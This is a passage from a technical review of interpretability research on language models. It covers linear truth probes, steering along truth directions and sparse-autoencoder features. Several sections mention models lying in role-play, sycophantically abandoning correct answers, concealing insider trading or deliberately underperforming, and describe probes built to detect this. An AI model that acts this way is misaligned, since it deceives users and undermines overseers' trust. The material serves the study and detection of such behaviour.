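Marks and Tegmark call a probe that uses this direction a mass-mean probe. It involves no training, so it is simpler than logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best predict the labels. Those weights need not point along the feature.

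Suppose truth lies along t = (1, 0), and another feature f = (0.6, 0.8) varies independently of truth. A true statement has the activation (1, 0) + s·f and a false one has (−1, 0) + s·f, where s can be anything from −2 to 2. The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0), which points exactly along t. But classifying statements by this direction produces some errors, because the component along t is 1 + 0.6s for true statements, which can be as low as −0.2, and −1 + 0.6s for false ones, which can be as high as 0.2.

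The direction w = (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to f. Every true statement has a reading of 0.8 along w and every false one has −0.8, whatever the value of s. Logistic regression therefore converges on w, which classifies perfectly but points 37° away from the truth direction. In a model that stores many overlapping features, many of them can turn the probe away from the truth direction in this way.

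Marks and Tegmark always use θ for interventions, but to classify new statements from the same dataset, their probe uses the weights Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. They prove that Σ⁻¹θ is the direction logistic regression would find if the classes were normally distributed with the same covariance. On other datasets, where the covariance may differ, the probe uses θ without Σ⁻¹.

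Taking a difference in means isolates truth only if f is independent of truth in the dataset. If the two are correlated, the means differ along both, as they do for affirmative city statements in the table above. It is also not always the best method, since it steered poorly in the study of conflicting instructions.

### Transfer between datasets

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the city statements, the number comparisons or the "likely" dataset, and tested them on every other dataset. For the 13B and 70B models, accuracy was generally high, and difference in means, logistic regression and Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method did about equally well. Probes trained only on number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, even though the two topics have almost nothing in common. However, affirmative translations are also the statements for which truth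 is hardest to distinguish from probability.

The negated statements are a better test. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved accuracy mainly on negated translations, where the probable ending is usually false. The probe can't have done this by detecting "not" and reversing its judgement of probability, because it is linear. It computes a weighted sum, in which one input can't change the sign of another's contribution. If the same weights work for affirmative and negated statements, the model must already have combined the negation with the rest of the sentence.

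Probes trained on "likely" did well on affirmative translations but worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false. Together, these results make it unlikely that the truth probes only track how probable a text is. They also counter Levinstein and Herrmann's finding about "not", at least for simple statements and larger models. In the 7B model, probes transferred less well, and statements in the plot of the comparisons clustered by surface details such as the word "eighty".

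### Making the model treat false statements as true

For the intervention, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled translations and then a third to label. They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if the statement was false, and subtracted the direction if the statement was true. They reported the normalised indirect effect on D, the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). If D is −0.8 for false statements, 0.5 after the intervention and 0.7 for true statements, the effect is (0.5 + 0.8)/(0.7 + 0.8) = 0.87. For true statements, "true" and "false" swap roles in this calculation. The table gives the effect of turning false into true first, then that of turning true into false.

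| Training data | 13B: difference in means | 13B: logistic regression | 70B: difference in means | 70B: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.58, 0.89 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.95 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.67, 1.01 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.66, 1.03 | 0.54, 1.02 |
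| Likely | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.46 |

In the 13B model, a direction computed from statements about cities almost completely reversed the model's judgement of Spanish vocabulary. A logistic regression probe trained on the same data had hardly any effect, although the direction and the probe were about equally accurate on translations. In the 70B model the difference in effect is much smaller, and logistic regression sometimes has the larger effect.

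Part of the 13B gap may come from the length of the added vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would move the average false statement's activation to the average true one's, as measured by that direction's own probe. For difference in means, the added vector is θ itself. In the two-dimensional example, the two averages differ by only 1.6 along the logistic regression direction w, so the experimenter adds 1.6w = (1.28, −0.96). This moves the activation by 1.28 along the truth direction, compared with 2 for difference in means. Length probably isn't the full explanation, because Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction, and difference in means still improved the score far more than the probe's weights did.

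The pushes were also larger overall than this scaling suggests. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated the 13B experiment with the direction from cities and their negations, adding it at two token positions in each of seven consecutive layers. These additions accumulate, so by the seventh layer the residual stream could contain up to seven copies of a vector meant to match the natural difference by itself. An effect near 1 therefore doesn't show that a natural-sized change along the direction is enough. The reproduction found effects of 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97, so the results aren't an accident of one group's code.

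### The awkward control

The last row of the table is hard to explain by truth alone. In the 13B model, the difference in means between probable and improbable text, none of it factual, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. These effects are weaker than those of the direction from city statements, but stronger than those of the direction from both kinds of comparison, which does concern truth. Yet the "likely" probe is bad at distinguishing true from false statements in general.

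The choice of test statements probably explains much of this. All the interventions in the table used affirmative translations, whose truth and probability correlate at 0.95. A false translation ends in a word that doesn't fit, much like a passage that ends in the 100th most likely token. If the model labels a translation by how well the last word fits, pushing along a "fits well" direction will change the label without affecting any representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark point to the same correlation, but leave the strength of this direction as an open question. They were also surprised that adding "smaller than" statements made the 13B direction better at classifying translations but much worse at changing the model's answers.

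The interventions therefore show that the city direction is causal, but not that it works by changing truth rather than plausibility. Negated translations would be a fairer test, because a plausibility direction should push the model towards the wrong answer, while a truth direction should still push it towards the right one. The evidence that separates truth from probability comes from the transfer experiments, which don't involve any intervention. The model may well have a causal truth direction, but neither set of experiments establishes this alone, and combining them assumes that the part of the direction that classifies negated statements also changes the answers.

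The effect is also measured on only two output tokens, "TRUE" and "FALSE", and a direction might change many unrelated words too. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which counts only how much the effect on correct tokens exceeds the effect on control tokens.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they studied only simple statements and one family of models, and that their data can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Negation doesn't help, because most people also know that Paris is not in Spain. TruthfulQA is better suited to this, since many of its false answers are popular misconceptions, but a direction fitted to it could reflect caution instead of truth. Statements on which a speaker's beliefs differ from the facts would be more informative. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) later tested eight published probes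 on such statements in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* and found that many failed when the model played a character with false beliefs.

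## How far truth directions generalise

Marks and Tegmark's truth directions worked across topics as different as number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary, but most of the statements they tested were short and factual, with no question attached. If a model has a single direction for truth, that direction should also work for other kinds of statement, in other layers and after other prompts. Research since 2024 suggests that models have some directions that work widely and others that work for only one kind of statement.

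### A direction that flips under negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, tried to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann had found. They collected statements on six topics, such as cities, chemical symbols and inventors, and added a negated version of each. They took the activations at the final token in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and modelled each one as

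a = μ + τ·g + τ·p·f

Here μ is the average activation over the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction g points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The flipping direction f points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

This explains why the probes failed. The mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones is 2(g + f) for affirmative statements and 2(g − f) for negated ones. The dot product of g + f and g − f is |g|² − |f|², whatever the angle between g and f. A difference-in-means direction from affirmative statements therefore ranks negated ones correctly if g is longer than f, and backwards if f is longer.

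In the formula, τ·p is the truth value of the statement with any "not" removed. For "The city of Paris is not in Australia", τ is 1 and p is −1, so the product is −1, the same as for the false claim that Paris is in Australia. The direction f could therefore represent whether the claim without "not" is true, or only the word association that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

On topics left out of training, the AUROC along g was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along f, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. To count the dimensions involved, Bürger and colleagues averaged the true and the false activations separately within each dataset, which removed most of the variation unrelated to truth. Two components explained more than 60% of the remaining variance, and their cosine similarities to g and f were 0.98 and 0.97. Adding German translations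 and statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no third large component. Without the averaging, the two components explained only about 10% of the variance.

A classifier built on g and trained only on simple facts also detected lies that the model told in role-play, such as when it played an estate agent hiding a termite problem. It classified 94% of 104 unambiguous replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

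After Bürger and colleagues removed both truth dimensions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, although it failed on other topics. They therefore claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. They didn't test whether changing either dimension affects the output.

### Training on many tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for a general truth direction by training probes on more varied data. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA scored 82% on new questions from that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, barely better than guessing.

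They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other types: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completions. The difference-in-means probe averaged 70% accuracy on Llama-2-7b-chat, while asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 65%. The same probe reached 77% on Mistral-7B. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of tasks mattered more than the amount of data.

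The probe was tested on tasks it had not been trained on, so the model must represent something that correct answers to different tasks share. The result is weaker evidence for a compact feature, because the probe can combine the outputs of several dozen attention heads from different layers. Probes on a single layer's residual stream scored at least 3 points lower.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), probes trained only on simple statements also worked on exam and trivia questions. On the exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on those questions. Keeping only the trivia answers that the probe rated as probably true raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 55% to 64%, but discarded about a fifth of its answers. On a version of the model with random weights, probe AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

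Bao and colleagues also trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes succeeded on none of six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the 70B model trained to follow instructions. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The trend is suggestive, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and tested only one layer in each model.

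### The same statement at different depths

The choice of layer matters a great deal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using nine tasks that take different amounts of work to check. The last column gives the share of the activations' variance that lies along each task's own probe at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

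| Task | What the statement contains | Share of variance along the probe |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | The country a city is in | 17.0% |
| F1 | The same with "not" | 13.6% |
| F2 | Two such facts joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| F3 | How many of two cities are in a country | 3.3% |
| F4 | How many of five cities are in a country | 1.1% |
| F5 | How many of six cities are in each of two countries | 1.1% |
| A1 | A sum with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
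| A2 | A sum with two operations | 0.7% |
| A3 | A sum with three operations | 0.5% |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on F0 separates true from false city statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But when the statements are negated, the same probe almost always ranks false ones above true ones in layers 4 to 10 (AUROC near 0). It ranks them correctly in the middle layers. A researcher who tested only affirmative statements would have no reason to choose layer 16 over layer 6.

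To explain the reversal, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions from Bürger and colleagues accounts for at different layers.

| Layer | Flipping direction f | General direction g |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | declining | larger than f |

These shares are rough proxies for |f|² and |g|². If f and g are perpendicular, the cosine between the true-minus-false differences of affirmative and negated statements is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. After layer 12, g is longer than f and the cosine becomes positive, so the probe trained on affirmative statements starts to work on negated ones.

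Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements separated most clearly there in a closely related Llama model. Layer 12 is also where the two directions are equally strong. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

This reading is convincing, partly because Marks and Tegmark's plots of Llama-2-13B show the same sequence. Early layers may represent whether the city and country match, and later layers may combine this with "not". Changing f in an early layer and checking whether g changes in a later one would test this directly, but neither study intervened on the model. The sequence also complicates Bao and colleagues' comparison of models, because they tested Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and Llama-2-13B at layer 13, close to where the two directions balance.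 Partial success on negation may therefore reflect the layer as much as the model's capability.

Truth becomes readable much later in the network for arithmetic than for facts about cities. It also becomes readable late for the counting tasks F4 and F5. F3 behaves like the simple factual tasks, presumably because a model can check two cities separately without counting. The probe's performance drops when the list reaches three cities and falls little further with four or five.

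Probes also transfer less well to harder tasks. A probe trained on F3 scores 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 reaches 0.82, so the activations contain information that the F3 probe misses. Probes trained on A2 score below 0.65 on A3. By contrast, a probe trained on A1 averages 0.96 on the simple factual tasks at layer 25. Truth therefore seems to share a direction across subjects as different as addition and geography, as long as the statements are easy to check.

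The failures on hard tasks may occur because the models can't judge the statements, rather than because the truth direction doesn't generalise. Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the models could judge the statements in their output. If an 8B model can't work out a three-operation sum while reading it, it has no judgement of the sum's truth for a direction to represent. Harder statements are also longer, which could affect the probes. The difficulty boundary did recur in all four models, however.

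### Instructions and surrounding text

Poulis and colleagues next placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple factual tasks, the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. Probes trained on A2 had transferred weakly to these tasks without the added text, but with it they transferred well, with an average AUROC of 0.96.

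When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions closely matched those from bare statements, so the question alone did not cause the change. Replacing the question with random words and keeping "Answer:" shifted the directions somewhat but did not improve transfer. The most likely explanation is that the activations at "Answer:" partly represent the reply the model is about to give. A probe there may then detect an upcoming "yes" instead of the truth of the statement, and "yes" means the same thing for statements about sums and cities.

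Schouten and others (2025), cited by Poulis and colleagues, found that a premise placed before a statement can also change how a truth direction classifies it. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how far directions turn when a relevant passage precedes the statement. They studied four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they told the model to support it in one prompt and refute it in another, then subtracted the activation for the false reply from the activation for the true one.

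The angle between the vectors with and without the passage was nearly 90° in early layers and much smaller in the middle ones, then stayed level or rose again. Passages that contradicted the model's own knowledge consistently turned the vector further than passages that agreed with that knowledge. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a contradicting passage turned the vector 13° to 22° further than random or unrelated text did.

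These angles may have little to do with truth. For a true statement, the vector is the "support" activation minus the "refute" activation; for a false one, it is the reverse. A statement has the same label with and without the passage, so swapping every "true" and "false" label would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. The experiment may therefore show how context changes the activations that lead the model to agree or disagree. Adarsh and colleagues report that steering along the vectors reliably flips the output, but steering along a vector for agreement would also flip it.

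### From general to specific

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that models have truth directions at many levels of generality, from ones that work for every type of statement to ones that work for only one type. They wrote or adapted definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. "Peter Pan can fly" is an example of a fictional truth. They trained probes on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over each statement's tokens.

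Probes trained on one type generally worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also transferred to some earlier tests of deception, in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms. But they scored only about 0.55 on two new datasets.

The first dataset contains sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user with impressive credentials had endorsed an answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user, which happened 8.5% of the time. In the honest comparison cases, the user endorsed the answer the model had already given.

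In the second dataset, called expectation-inverted, the prompt instructs the model to play a dishonest person. The user now expects false statements, so true ones count as lies. A probe that detected truth and ignored the role-play would score near 0, because the labels are reversed. A score near chance suggests that the instruction changed what the probe could detect. It's debatable whether a truth direction should pass this test, because honesty towards a user who has asked for falsehoods is a different property from truth.

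A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general directions exist even where transfer fails. They are right that one weighted sum separates the classes in every dataset, but the model need not represent truth as a single variable. Suppose truth varies as ±1, only along coordinate 1 for facts and only along coordinate 2 for sycophantic answers. A probe trained on facts alone would find (1, 0) and be at chance on sycophancy, while one trained on both would find (1, 1) and classify everything correctly, even though the two kinds of truth lie along different coordinates.

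Transfer to data outside the training set is therefore better evidence for a shared feature. Truth directions transfer to the five types of statement and, to a lesser degree, to Liu and colleagues' new tasks, but not to sycophantic lying.

Ying and colleagues also erased the directions shared by all datasets, then those shared by smaller groups. New probes still found directions that worked well on one dataset but were near chance on most others. In a separate experiment, they erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth. Probes for the other types still worked on their own data but no longer transferred to some of the remaining types. A model fitted to these results gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six datasets, which fits a mix of partly shared directions better than a clean division between general and specific ones.

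### When two probes agree

If two probes point in different directions, the model might represent two kinds of truth. The usual measure, the cosine, can be misleading here, because activations hardly vary along most of the available dimensions. Ying and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probe directions a and b, it is

aᵀΣb / √((aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For example, suppose the variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The probes a = (1, 5) and b = (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92. Their Mahalanobis similarity is (4 − 0.25)/(4 + 0.25) = 0.88, because they disagree only where the activations barely vary.

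Across pairs of datasets, this similarity predicted the AUROC of a transferred probe with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Such a close fit is partly to be expected, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes was trained on the same dataset and classifies it almost perfectly. A second probe whose scores closely follow the first will also classify it well.

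The measure is still useful as a correction, because low ordinary cosines, including those between Poulis and colleagues' prompts, are weak evidence that a model has separate truth directions. Their transfer tests provide stronger evidence, and on the factual tasks these tests also showed large drops in performance at some layers.

Sycophancy was closer to the other kinds of truth before the models were trained as assistants. In the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the other types (leaving out ethics) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the assistant versions they scored 0.62 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain why assistants are more sycophantic. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, since they didn't reverse the separation and check whether sycophancy changed. In two Qwen models the difference appeared only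 when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.

### Steering with a general direction

Ying and colleagues tested truth directions causally on 1,024 factual questions, pairing each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 15 and measured the change in log P(correct) − log P(wrong). Most directions specific to one dataset increased this difference, and the average change across all of them was +0.05. Surprisingly, the general direction reduced it by an average of 0.07.

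These effects are small. A change of +0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 1.05, and −0.07 multiplies it by 0.93. The effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The specific directions that worked mainly lowered the probability of the wrong answer. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but it raised that of the wrong answer more.

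At first sight this contradicts the earlier steering results, but the experiments asked the models to do different things.

| Experiment | Source of the direction | What the model had to do | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark, 13B model | Statements about cities | Label a given statement as true or false | 0.77 and 0.90 of the natural difference |
| Li and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | Answers to TruthfulQA questions | Write answers to questions of the same kind | Score rose from 30.5% to 42.3% |
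| Ying and colleagues, specific | One dataset, after removing shared directions | Prefer the right answer to a wrong one | +0.05 on average |
| Ying and colleagues, general | All datasets, including sycophantic lies | Prefer the right answer to a wrong one | −0.07 on average |

Marks and Tegmark gave their model a statement and had it output a verdict on whether the statement was true, so a direction that represents the verdict should change the output. Ying and colleagues' model had to recall a name, and there is no obvious reason why making it represent the text so far as "true" would make the right name more likely. Li and colleagues' task is closer, but their vectors also had only small effects on other question-answering benchmarks.

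The studies also used different directions, and neither earlier study steered with one fitted to all kinds of truth at once. Ying and colleagues' general direction came partly from sycophantic lies, and they suggest that this part may explain why steering with it lowered performance. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered performance even more. Their result therefore doesn't overturn the earlier ones, but it does challenge the assumption that the direction that detects truth most widely is also the one the model uses. The example with (1, 1) shows how a probe could find a general direction that the model never computes as a single quantity.

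The challenge is still preliminary because Ying and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. A push of the same size in a random direction might well change these log probabilities by a few hundredths.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, included that control in a study of whether a model's activations distinguish correct from incorrect answers. They compared steering along a probe's direction with two controls of the same length, steering along a random direction and along the part of that random direction perpendicular to the probe's. The main reported effect is a 9.1-point shift in the rate of false answers, across six models according to the abstract but in Qwen2-7B alone according to the introduction. This shift supports a causal correctness direction only to the extent that it exceeds the shifts from the two controls.

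Cho and colleagues tested probes on 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that they worked best when the activations were first reduced to between 2 and 8 dimensions. In GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. Extra dimensions give a probe more noise to fit, so the best number of dimensions depends partly on how many labelled examples are available. Distributed alignment search found at most five causal dimensions, but it can use pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

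Although the truth signal is compact, probes trained on one question-answering dataset didn't transfer well to others, scoring between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-trained models with at least a billion parameters.

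## Sparse autoencoders: finding features without labels

Researchers found the truth directions in the last two sections by setting out to look for truth and choosing statements for that purpose. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands or millions of directions from activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each one represents. This lets them find features that nobody thought to look for, but training doesn't guarantee that a direction represents anything or that the language model uses it.

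### Rebuilding an activation from a few parts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on activations saved from a language model, usually from one layer, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers, one for each of its units:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up one direction per unit, each multiplied by that unit's value:

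x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The weights wᵢ determine when unit i is active, and dᵢ is the direction, of length 1, that the unit adds to the rebuilt activation. The numbers bᵢ and the vector c are learned offsets. The directions dᵢ form the dictionary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, put its usual size at 16 to 128 times the number of dimensions in the activation. For an activation with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 65,000 to 524,000 units.

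Training minimises the average over many tokens of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second, an L1 penalty, penalises active units. Without the L1 penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each coordinate two units, one for positive values and one for negative ones, and we would learn nothing about the model's features. If the model stores many features in superposition and each text expresses only a few of them, the way to rebuild the activations with the smallest penalty should be to use roughly one unit per feature.

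This loss uses no concept labels. A person or another language model assigns concepts only after training, by reading the texts on which a unit is most active and writing a description. The choice of training text still matters, because a dictionary can't learn a feature that rarely appears in the text.

### Deciding which units stay active

A small example shows why researchers have tried several versions of the encoder. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, −1). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions. A text contains only the first feature, at strength 2, so its activation is x = (2, 0). The readings along the three directions are 2, 1.2 and 0. The second feature is absent, and its reading is 1.2 only because d₂ overlaps with d₁.

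| Encoder | Unit values | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, offsets of 0 | 2, 1.2, 0 | (2.72, 0.96) | 1.44 |
| ReLU, offsets of −0.6 | 1.4, 0.6, 0 | (1.76, 0.48) | 0.29 |
| ReLU, offsets of −1.2 | 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) | 1.44 |
| Top-K with K = 1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |

With ReLU, an offset large enough to reduce the false reading to zero also subtracts 1.2 from the correct one. The L1 penalty also shrinks the unit's value. If a single feature has strength s and the unit's value is f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With s = 2 and λ = 0.5, the unit's value is 1.75, and any feature weaker than 0.25 gets a value of zero.

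Top-K avoids this by keeping the K largest readings unchanged and setting the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU sets every reading below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Its penalty counts the active units instead of adding up their values, so a strongly active unit adds no more to the penalty than a weakly active one.

A Top-K sparse autoencoder keeps the K most active features for every token, although some tokens express more features than others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features, in which the number of active features varied. Top-K recovered 98.4% of the features with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50. BatchTopK, a variant that shares one budget of active features across many tokens,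 rebuilds activations more accurately than Top-K. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, neither BatchTopK nor JumpReLU consistently did less harm to the model's predictions when rebuilt activations replaced the originals.

### From small models to Claude and GPT-4

Two groups reported within weeks of each other in 2023 that sparse autoencoders find interpretable directions in small models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained them mainly on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To score a unit, they had GPT-4 describe what the texts that activated it most had in common. A language model then used the description to predict the unit's values on other texts, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual values.

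The first five units in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so many descriptions were rough. Dictionary units still scored far higher on average than single coordinates, random directions or principal components. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the decline may partly reflect the scoring method, which measures only when a unit is active, not its effect on the output.

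The experimenters also tested whether changing some units changed the model's output. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should name Bob. The experimenters patched in dictionary values from a version of the sentence with another name in place of Bob. They needed to patch fewer dictionary units than principal components to bring the output equally close to the other sentence's output. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. In another test, removing a unit that was active on apostrophes mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as expected from the unit's description.

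In the study that argued for combinations of neurons as the better unit of analysis, Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features. Its researchers later extended the method to an eight-layer model. In an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, they said they had again found interpretable features, but had no clear evidence that these were the "true features" or that they had found them all.

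In 2024, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models. Leo Gao and others, who introduced Top-K autoencoders, applied them to GPT-4. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They chose the middle layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there.

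| Units in the dictionary | Share never active in 10 million tokens | Units remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many units as the middle one, but only about four times as many that activated at least once in the test. In each of the three dictionaries, fewer than 300 units were active on an average token. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts generally need a larger dictionary to get their own units.

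Most of the units tested did not simply duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of units had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Randomly chosen units were also more interpretable on average than randomly chosen neurons.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and a faulty program

The best-known unit in these dictionaries responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It is also active on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and on images of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text.

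To measure how well the name fits, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating texts from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Texts with strong activations matched the name well. Those with weaker activations matched it less well, and some concerned other bridges or tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the unit is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Both observations can be true because the name describes only the unit's strong activations, so activity alone does not show that the text mentions the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already noted that specificity falls as activations weaken, but they worried less about weak activations because the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most.

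To test whether a unit affects the output, they clamped it, meaning that they held its value at a chosen number T while the model ran. For a unit with value f and direction d, this changes the activation to

x′ = x + (T − f)d

"Scaling Monosemanticity" changed a feature's value and added only the resulting difference in the autoencoder's reconstruction to the model's activation, so whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stayed in place. When the paper clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

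This shows that the direction can control the output in a way that fits its name. It is weaker evidence of what the unit normally does, because no ordinary text produces a value that high. A clamping test is more informative when the unit's description predicts one particular answer. Another unit is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The experimenters gave the model a program that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped this unit to five times its maximum. The model's output was 3 instead of 2, with an explanation that the function returns a sum.

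A third unit responds to errors in code. It is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Clamping it to three times its maximum made the model continue a correct program with an invented error message. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum on a faulty program made the model give the output the program would have produced without the fault.

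These values are also outside the normal range, but there is some evidence about the addition unit from normal operation. Templeton and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributed to the output when the model worked out the result of code that uses an addition function, and the addition unit was among the ten largest contributors.

### Dictionaries anyone can download

Training a large dictionary is expensive, so most researchers use published ones. The table shows those that appear in several experiments from 2026.

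| Dictionary | Language model | Layers and units in those experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | About 16,000 units at layer 20 of the 2B model, 131,000 at layers 17 and 32 of the 9B model |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 1B and 4B | Available for every layer |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Available for every layer |
| Goodfire's dictionary | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | About 65,000 units at layer 19 |
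| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B | About 32,000 units at layer 20 |

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope date from 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 from 2025. Qwen-Scope was in use by May 2026. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) used Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope to find units for individual languages. Researchers often apply a dictionary trained on a base model to the version trained to follow instructions. If instruction training changed a feature's direction, the dictionary may describe the instruction-trained model less well than the base model.

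### What the dictionary loses

The Claude dictionaries' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Even a small share of the variance can contain an important feature. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction for sums with one operation accounted for only about 1% of the variance. A dictionary could miss a direction like that completely and still explain about 99% of the variance.

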